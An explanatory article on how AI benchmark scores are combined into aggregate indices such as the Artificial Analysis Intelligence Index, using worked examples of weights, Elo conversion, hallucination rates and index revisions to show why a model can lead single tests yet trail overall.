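# Why an AI model can lead individual benchmarks and still trail on aggregate capability indices

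## Benchmarks, indices and harnesses: the background

In November 2026, Google's language model Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on several tests, including one of office automation and one of legal research, but third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a single number. Google reported the first places in its launch announcement, which AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) summarises. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that runs the index, reported the third place in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

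A model can lead individual benchmarks and trail on an aggregate index, and both results can be correct. Nobody can tell how capable a language model is from its design, so models are compared by giving them the same tasks and counting the correct answers. Each benchmark covers one kind of work under one set of conditions, while an index combines several benchmarks into an overall ranking. Developers quote both when they launch a model, and rankings matter in the industry. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) called the Artificial Analysis index closely watched and reported that Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked Google after a new Meta model passed every Google model on it.

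### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Finance Agent, for example, is a set of research tasks of the kind a financial analyst does. A model's score is the number it gets under the scoring rule. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists a score of 69.47% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as of 19 November 2026. Most scores are percentages, but some are Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

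An index is one number computed from a model's scores on several benchmarks. In the simplest kind the number is a weighted average,

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score on one benchmark, each w is the weight of that benchmark, and the weights add up to 1. The Intelligence Index has this form. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts its nine benchmarks into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and gives each category a quarter of the total.

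A language model on its own only turns text, and sometimes images, into more text. To let it edit a file or search a database, testers need a harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. A shared harness is the same for all models in a comparison. For example, Artificial Analysis uses mini-swe-agent to run every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. A custom harness is built or tuned for a single benchmark or a single model. Artificial Analysis also has a separate ranking of coding agents with no shared harness, where Neon runs in Google's Antigravity CLI and the Claude models run in Anthropic's Claude Code.

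Many developers also offer an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon has four settings: low, medium, high (the default) and xhigh. Neon ranked third on the index when running at xhigh. Each row in a ranking therefore describes a model at a particular setting, which is easy to forget when a headline gives only the model's name.

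A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests and collects those of others, added a harder set of mathematics problems when MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, was nearing saturation. Single questions can also become saturated. CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 70 problems, and seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40 in its index, since a problem that every model always solves adds the same amount to every score. Version 4.0 of the index replaced three whole tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

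Scores can also rise because a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. If the questions appear on the internet, they can end up in the model's training text, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Private test sets guard against this by keeping tasks or answers unpublished. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 657 private tasks for AutomationBench, the office-automation benchmark from the software company Zapier. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. For some of its tests, Epoch AI publishes full records of the runs but blocks automated web crawlers from accessing them.

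### One test run, from task to score

Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions with short answers. Many newer ones are agentic, meaning that the model works through a task in many steps and uses tools. AA-Briefcase, which imitates office projects that last several weeks, is a good example to follow from beginning to end because Artificial Analysis has published the benchmark's prompts and limits.

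A run begins with one of 91 tasks. The source material resembles what an employee would find on a company drive: spreadsheets, chat exports, interview transcripts and board papers. A harness called Stirrup copies the files for the relevant week into a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. If the task builds on earlier weeks, the model may get the same standard versions of the earlier work as every other model, so that poor work in one week does not affect its results in the next.

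The harness then starts the model with a prompt. One part sets general rules: the model has up to 500 steps, cannot ask a user questions, and must submit its work by calling a tool named "finish". Another part describes the sandbox, the project and the task, and lists the exact names of the files to deliver. Some instructions cover details of the command line. For instance, each command starts afresh, so changing folders in one command has no effect on the next.

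The model then writes a command, the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Each exchange is a turn. The model has one tool for running commands and code. Its only other tools are those for ending the run and, if it can process images, one for viewing them. The record grows long over hundreds of turns, so some harnesses shorten or summarise the older parts. In the Terminal-Bench runs, mini-swe-agent instead shows the model the full record at every turn.

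A run ends when the model calls the finish tool with a short summary and a list of files, when it calls a second tool to give the task up as impossible, or when the harness cuts it off at 500 turns. AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode 2.0 have different rules for unfinished work, so a slow but competent model would fare differently on them. In AA-Briefcase, files that the model never submits don't count. In FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of changes to real open-source software, a model that runs out of time still gets a grade for the code as it stands.

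The last step, grading, also varies between benchmarks. In AA-Briefcase, other language models check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each check from a panel of three models by different developers, to limit any bias towards models from the judge's own developer, and combines the verdicts into an Elo rating. Terminal-Bench uses test programs written for each task instead of judges. They run on a separate machine image that the model can't access, and the model passes only if every test succeeds. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that each AutomationBench task takes place in a small simulated company, and that the grade depends on the state of the company when the model finishes. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a model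 earns credit for the share of objectives it completes, but gets zero if it breaks something it had to leave intact.

From single grades to a benchmark score is a short step. Four of the nine benchmarks in the index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 among them, use a measure called pass@1, the share of first attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k,

where p is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k counts all attempts, including repeats. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and each model tries each of them three times, so k is 198. A model that succeeds in 99 attempts scores 50%, and one more success is worth about half a percentage point. The repeats are there because the same model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Epoch AI has run most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the same reason.

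All-or-nothing grading can turn a modest difference in reliability into a large difference in score. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion. If a model meets each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it passes a 13-criterion task with a probability of 0.9¹³, or about 25%. At 95% per criterion, the probability of passing is about 51%, roughly twice as high. The real criteria are surely not independent, so the true figures will differ, but the effect will be in the same direction.

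Benchmark scores can also reflect things that have little to do with the ability being tested. Each question in GPQA Diamond has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, because the scoring program gave no points for answers that were not in the required format.

### Leading a test and leading an average

Even if every score were exact, tests and averages could disagree. Take four imaginary models and three tests with equal weights:

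| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A, B and C each lead one test and average 70, while D leads none and averages 80. Leading a test is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for leading the average, because the average also depends on the margins. A beats D by 10 points on the first test but loses by 20 on each of the other two, a net loss of 30 points, or 10 points in the average.

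If an index is a weighted average of test scores and all the weights are positive, a model that beats a rival on every test also beats it in the index. So if the leader on one test trails a rival in the index, the rival must have beaten it on at least one other test.

The result also depends on the weights. D scores 80 on every test, so it averages 80 under any weights. If test 1 has weight w and the other two share the rest, A's average is 90w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 30w, which exceeds 80 once w is greater than two thirds. An index can also favour one test without openly giving it more weight. If the makers of the index replace test 3 with a near-copy of test 1, on which A again scores 90 and D again scores 80, the three tests still have equal weights on paper. But two of them now measure the same thing, and A draws level with D at 80.

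A saturated benchmark does little to separate the leading models in an average, because their scores on it are nearly the same. If every leading model scored between 97 and 99 on one of three equally weighted tests, a developer could advertise first place on that test, but the lead would add at most two thirds of a point to the model's average.

### Three sources of disagreement

The numbers in the table could have different explanations. One is the design of the index. Its makers decide which tests to include and how to combine them, and a different choice can produce a different leader from the same set of models. No choice is neutral, including giving every test equal weight.

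A's 90 might also reflect how testers ran the test, such as with a favourable harness, a higher effort setting or a lenient grader. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes that different evaluation settings explain the gap, but it could not trace the exact cause because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and other settings. Testers also run GDP.pdf differently. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, sends each model the original document file and has one model judge the answers. Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks but sends extracted text and page images and uses a different judge, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

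The remaining possibility is that A really is better at the work in test 1 and worse at the rest. Researchers call a model's profile jagged when it does well on some kinds of task and poorly on others that people find no harder. In that case, the test and the index disagree because of a real difference in ability rather than a measurement flaw. The index is an accurate average but a poor guide for someone who only needs the work in test 1.

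A published ranking seldom shows which of these explanations applies, and more than one can apply at once. Further work can partly separate them. If reweighting the same scores reverses a ranking, the ranking depends on how the index combines its tests. If a model's score on the same tasks changes with the harness or effort setting, the test conditions affect the result. A gap that persists across harnesses, settings and several tests of the same kind of work is better evidence of a real difference in ability.

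## A weighted average with six different leaders: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, although it led only three of the nine tests and five other models led the rest. One of those five, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but finished 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and many of the scores, so readers can trace most of that gap to particular tests.

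### Nine tests and their weights

The four categories count equally, but the tests within them do not. Artificial Analysis uses these weights:

| Category | Test | Weight | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo rating |
| | AutomationBench | 5% | Average share of objectives completed, with zero for a task if the model breaks something |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
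| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Average rubric score, with zero for an attempt that fails a blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of attempts that pass every test |
| | CritPt | 10% | Share of correct answers on 40 hard problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination rate (5%) |
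| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of correct answers |

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from five scientific fields, which a model carries out at a command line. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Tests with private tasks or answers carry 60% of the total weight.

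A test's weight does not depend on how many tasks it has. CritPt and HLE-Diamond have the same weight, but CritPt has only 40 problems that count, so each is worth a quarter of an index point, while each HLE-Diamond question is worth a hundredth of a point.

### Different scores on one scale

Eight of the nine tests already produce percentages, but the percentages mean different things. A model that gets 60% on Terminal-Bench fully succeeded in 60% of its attempts. On AutomationBench, a model could get 60% by completing three fifths of the objectives in every task without finishing a single task. FrontierCode combines both approaches. An attempt scores zero if it fails a blocking check, which tests for faults that would stop the project's maintainers from accepting the change. Any other attempt gets partial credit from a rubric.

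AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because an Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1000. It then converts each rating with the formula

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000),

where "clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 counts as 0%, 1000 as 25% and 2500 as 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, led the test at launch with 1812, which converts to 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index score.

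Dividing by 2000 in the formula acts as a second weight. On the conventional Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. In the formula, that lead becomes 5 percentage points, or 0.75 index points. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 index points, even though the official weight would still be 15%. The company reserves the right to change these constants as models improve, so that the test can still distinguish between them.

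The choice of tasks has a similar effect in the percentage tests. On the 40 hard CritPt problems, Opus 5.5 scores 61% and Kimi 45%. If both models had also solved the 30 easier problems that the index leaves out, they would have scored about 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. In GDP.pdf, all-or-nothing grading keeps the gaps small. The best model at launch passed only 33% of the time, so no two models could differ by more than 33 points on the test, or 1.65 points in the index.

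### The launch results

Behind Opus 5.5 came OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 points and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50, and Kimi had 46. The leaders on the individual tests were:

| Test | Leader at launch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1812 Elo |
| AutomationBench | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 33% |
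| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% |
| CritPt | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 68% |

Some of these first places were worth very little. The later ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Sonnet 5.5 ahead of Opus 5.5 by 1811 to 1796 Elo, with overlapping confidence intervals. This 15-point lead adds about a tenth of a point to the index.

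Opus 5.5 won the index largely by staying close to the leader on the tests it did not win. It scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, four points behind Astra, and its largest known deficit was 11 points, on CritPt. A hypothetical model that matched the best score on every test would score about 62 on the index, only four points more than Opus 5.5.

The order changed a day later, when Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon scored 59 and came first on HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench. It took two of those first places from Opus 5.5, one from Astra and one from Argon. Going by the scores from both days, the nine tests still had six different leaders.

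Carbon was much weaker on AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1609 to Kimi's 1678. Kimi was also slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Together these two tests make up a quarter of the index, but Kimi still scored 13 points lower overall than Carbon, the new top model.

### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 12 points

In a weighted average, each test contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores. For Opus 5.5 and Kimi, the published figures give:

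| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points in favour of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 or less | 2.70 or more |
| CritPt | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.60 |
| AA-Briefcase, converted | 15% | 64.8 | 58.6 | 0.93 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 64 or less | 67 | −0.3 or lower |
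| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 48 (net score) | missing | unknown |
| AutomationBench | 5% | missing | missing | unknown |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | missing | missing | unknown |

Two of the entries are upper limits inferred from other results. Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the best open-weight model on FrontierCode, with 28%. Kimi presumably scored no higher, because Artificial Analysis counts it as an open-weight model even though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi at 67.2%, Carbon at 65.2% and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1% as the top three, so Opus 5.5 scored at most 64.1%.

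The first five rows add up to about 12.1 points, roughly the whole gap. If Kimi scored 28% on FrontierCode, the two models are about even on the other four tests combined. If it scored less, Kimi must have been ahead on those tests overall.

The sum cannot be exact. The two index scores are rounded, so a gap of 12 could be anything from 11 to 13. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, while the rating on the test's own leaderboard keeps changing as new models join. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) ran into the same problem when adding index scores to an online gallery of model designs. He computes a score for each category from the published results but copies the total from Artificial Analysis, because the four categories do not always average to it.

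More than half of the known gap comes from two tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, yet its one win is on the other Terminal-Bench test. Both Terminal-Bench tests take place at a command line, and Artificial Analysis uses the same harness and grading rule for both, so the content of the tasks is a more plausible explanation for the different results. Kimi seems to be much better at general software and system work than at scientific research.

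AA-Briefcase has the same weight as Terminal-Bench-Science but contributes only a quarter as much to the gap. This may be partly because Kimi really is closer to Opus 5.5 in office work, but the Elo conversion also affects the result. With a divisor of 1000, AA-Briefcase would have contributed 1.9 points instead of 0.9.

Kimi's lead over Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench gains it at least 0.3 index points and at most about 1.7. The upper limit assumes that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model on AutomationBench and GDP.pdf. Even then, it would have needed about 50% on Terminal-Bench to reach its overall score of 58, so Kimi led by at most about 17 percentage points. A perfect score on Terminal-Bench would have raised Kimi's total from 46 to about 49, which would still have left it behind Opus 5.5.

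Kimi's win is also narrow. Its 67.2% is 133 successes in 198 attempts, against 129 for Carbon and 127 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a lead of four successes could easily be chance. The 12-point gap in the index is much harder to attribute to chance, because it comes from large differences on several tests.

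Changing the weights would not easily reverse the order either. If Terminal-Bench counted for more and the other tests' weights shrank in proportion, Kimi would overtake Opus 5.5 only once Terminal-Bench made up between half and four fifths of the index, depending on Opus 5.5's exact score on it. Few people would call that an index of general ability, although it might suit a company that only wants to automate command-line work. Kimi has since moved up slightly, to 47, in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which uses a minor update of the index.

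### Knowing more and guessing less

The order of Opus 5.5 and Carbon at the top is much less secure, and it depends partly on how the index treats wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test to measure two things: how many facts a model knows, and whether it recognises what it does not know. A model can decline to answer a question. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The hallucination rate, as defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, is

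hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator of the hallucination rate includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and declined or partially answered the rest.

The test also has a net score, which runs from −100 to 100. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If a is the accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of incorrect answers is h(1 − a), so

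net score = 100 × (a − h(1 − a)).

Carbon has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. The formula gives 53.4, against a published score of 54, and rounding of the inputs explains the difference. For Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, from which the accuracy follows:

a = (0.48 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) ≈ 0.653.

Opus 5.5 therefore answers about 65% of the questions correctly, seven percentage points more than Carbon. On 3,000 questions, that is about 220 more correct answers. But Opus 5.5 also gives about 520 wrong answers, while Carbon gives about 140.

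The Intelligence Index does not use the net score. It uses accuracy with a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. Gemini 4 Argon, which has an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4%, makes a useful third case:

| Model | Net score | Index points for accuracy | Index points for non-hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
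| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 5.80 | 4.45 | 10.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 9.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 6.53 | 2.50 | 9.03 |

Carbon gains 1.2 points on Opus 5.5 here, about as much as its whole lead in the index (59 to 58). If the full 15% went to accuracy, Opus 5.5 would instead gain 1.1 points on Carbon, a swing of 2.3 points that would put Opus 5.5 back in first place, even allowing for rounding in the two totals. Which of the two models is "the most intelligent" therefore depends on how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with an admission of ignorance.

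At launch, Opus 5.5 led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 48 to Argon's 46, yet Argon earned more index points from the test. A model can therefore trail in the index even on a test it leads by headline score.

The net score counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, while the non-hallucination rate considers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows very little can therefore have a high non-hallucination rate. On an older set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate would earn it 4.95 of the 5 points available for non-hallucination in the current index, more than any of the three models above. It would earn few points for accuracy, which is a good reason to use both measures. Carbon's avoidance of false answers is probably worth more than 5% of the total to a user who would act on an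 answer without checking it, while the extra correct answers from Opus 5.5 may be worth more to someone who checks every answer anyway.

### What a weighted average assumes

In a weighted average, a higher score on one test offsets a lower score on another at a fixed rate set by their weights. One percentage point on Terminal-Bench-Science (15% weight) raises the index as much as 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), 3 points on GDP.pdf (5%) or 20 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. To offset a 25-point deficit on Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi would have needed a 37.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

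The top two models at launch show such a trade. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode, 46% to 42%, and Astra led by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 63% to 59%. Both tests have a weight of 15%, so each lead is worth 0.6 index points. The leads cancel out in the index, although the differences would matter to a software company or a research laboratory.

The rate is also the same at every level of ability. Improving from 0% to 10% on CritPt adds one index point, as does improving from 60% to 70%, even if the first improvement turns a useless physics assistant into an occasionally useful one. The index also doesn't require a minimum score on each test. If Opus 5.5 had failed every CritPt problem, it would have lost 6.1 points and still scored about 52, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Some other averages penalise a very low score on one test more heavily.

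Several of the individual tests are graded so that good work in one part of a task cannot make up for a serious failure in another. GDP.pdf uses all-or-nothing grading, for example, and AutomationBench gives a zero for any damage. The index is a weighted average, so a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable if the index is meant to describe average performance over a mixture of jobs, but less so if someone plans to give one model all of the jobs and needs each of them done properly.

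A single test score can also hide where two models differ. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 and Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly. Opus 5.5 led the test, 68% to 64%, only because it scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scored 50%. AA-Omniscience also gives weight to factual knowledge, so knowing many facts raises a model's scores on two tests in the General category.

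### The case for a single number

Artificial Analysis defends the index as a useful summary of overall ability and calls it a better basis for comparing language models than any other existing measure. The second claim is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of overall ability against which to compare the indices. The first is better supported, because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself with standard prompts and grading rules, and a model must do well at many kinds of work to score highly. When a developer quotes only the tests its model won, a buyer has no assurance that the testing was standardized or that the model does well at other kinds of work.

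Artificial Analysis also says that the index may not suit every use and that it consists mainly of text tasks in English. The company tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Some tests in the index do include images. In HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions have one, and a model that cannot read images is still graded on all 1,000.

Artificial Analysis offers separate indices for particular kinds of work, which reuse many of the same tests. Its Engineering Index includes both Terminal-Bench tests and FrontierCode. Its Healthcare & Medical Index adds a test of reasoning over long medical records, which is not part of the Intelligence Index. In earlier work on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues at the company found that models from three different laboratories led across the test's six subject areas. They advised users who need reliable knowledge to choose a model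 for their own subject instead of relying on general performance.

The total also leaves out cost, which Artificial Analysis reports alongside it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower than Opus 5.5 at launch but cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5 and $7.76 for Carbon. A buyer with a large volume of routine work might reasonably ignore the top of the ranking.

Raschka treats the index as a broad check on a new model and warns that a difference in score cannot show which design choice caused it, since training data, tool use and reasoning settings all affect the result. The gallery's category scores also show how widely a model's results can vary within one total. In early November, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 26.0 on the index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

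## Changing the tests in an index: September to October 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index. Four weeks later Astra had 57 points and Argon had 50, because version 5 of the index had replaced version 4.3. A revision like this changes the tests but not the models, so a shift in the ranking should come from the tests.

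Six models have published scores under both versions:

| Model | v4.3 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 44 | 32 | −12 |

The effort settings match for the first four models: Argon ran at high both times and the others at max. The software behind the scores changed slightly between September and October. The older scores for Opus 5.5 and Kimi, from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, belong to a patch release, v4.3.2. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests in an earlier patch in August, most scores moved by less than a point and the largest rise was 2.7 points. A patch could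 therefore explain much of a three-point change, but not a drop of 9 or 12 points.

Argon itself may also have changed. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 15% in September to 4% in October. Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in the meantime, but models on average scored slightly lower on the new set, while Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46. Google was still rolling the model out to selected users in September, so an update is possible. Such an update would have raised Argon's index score by about a third of a point, which makes the overall fall slightly harder to explain.

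### Five revisions in ten months

Version 5 was the fifth set of tests in 2026:

| Version | Date | Removed | Added or upgraded | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | not stated |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | New versions of Terminal-Bench, τ-Bench and GDPval-AA | about 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
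| 4.3 | 7 September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% |
| 5 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, new versions of three tests | 60% |

Artificial Analysis has given much the same three reasons each time for changing its tests. One is saturation. By January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 had scored 96.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the same reason in June, and GPQA Diamond in September.

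Another reason to change the tests is to bring them closer to real work. With version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks and gave half of the weight to three agentic tests. The largest was GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets. Version 5 dropped that test but added FrontierCode, whose tasks come from real software projects.

The third reason is to stop developers from gaming the index by training models on public questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private share to 40% in version 4.2 and announced that the share would rise further. The later increase from 45% to 60% comes entirely from FrontierCode.

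Private tests are an imperfect defence, since a developer can still train on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes sample AA-Briefcase tasks and a public subset of AA-Omniscience, so developers can see the format. But the company calibrated the subset to give the same results as the private questions, so a model that does much better on the public ones was probably trained on them.

Frequent revisions make scores from different months hard to compare. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an index score of 59 when Google released it on 2 September, but by the end of the month its score was 41, at high effort. Argon, Google's new flagship, scored 53. That put it 12 points ahead of the cheaper Flash on the same tests, but anyone who compared it with Flash's original score would have concluded that Argon was the worse model. Artificial Analysis had held back updates over the summer to keep the index stable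 during several major launches, then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5.

A small revision can change the top of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra under version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, but three days later the two were tied at 53 under version 4.3. Only two tests had changed, with a combined weight of 15%. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%, a gap equal to 0.7 points on the index.

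### What separated Argon and Astra

Most of the index changed in version 5. New tests made up 30% of the weight, and upgraded versions of Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-Omniscience made up another 35%. Tests carried over from the previous version made up the remaining 35%.

The published September scores explain the tie between Argon and Astra. Argon gained 0.5 points on Astra from AutomationBench and lost 0.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On AA-Omniscience, it lost 1.3 points for accuracy because it knew fewer facts, but gained 1.8 for guessing less often. Together, these results put Argon about 0.8 points ahead, so Astra must have led by about the same amount across the remaining tests, which made up 70% of the index.

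FrontierCode accounts for about a third of the new gap. Astra scored 42% on it, and 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, gives Argon's score as 25.7%. At a weight of 15%, this difference gives Astra 2.4 more index points than Argon.

Argon's scores on the two science tests and HLE-Diamond are missing, but their sum can be estimated from its total of 50. Subtracting its other known scores and a plausible allowance for GDP.pdf leaves about 18 or 19 points for these three tests, compared with about 23 for Astra's published scores. This difference of four or five points, together with the difference on FrontierCode, accounts for roughly the whole gap between the two models. The estimate is rough because it uses Argon's September rating for AA-Briefcase and a CritPt score that Astra achieved at high effort instead of max.

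As in September, Argon led AutomationBench and earned points for its low hallucination rate. But Version 5 gave more weight to software engineering and scientific research, where Astra was considerably stronger.

### The open-weight gap

The same revision widened the gap between the leader, Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 points to 12. Both figures compare these two models, so a change of models cannot explain the increase.

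However, the three-point gap was only a few days old. In early September, when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, the best open-weight models scored 44, nine points behind the leaders. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, four days before version 5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had passed even GPT-6 Astra on the index, and that Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 4 November. Under version 5, Kimi was 11 points behind Astra. The best model whose weights were already public scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

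One explanation is that harder tests reveal differences that easier ones hid. Results at different effort settings are good evidence for this. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low and max effort grew from 20 points to 29 under version 5, and that the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. Each comparison is between a model and itself, so neither open weights nor a developer's priorities can explain the wider gaps.

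If gaps generally grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2, GLM-5.3 looks typical, since its gap behind Opus 5.5 grew from 14 points on the old scores to 26 on the new ones. Kimi's gap should have grown from 3 points to about 5 or 6, but it grew to 12, so something else must have affected Kimi in particular.

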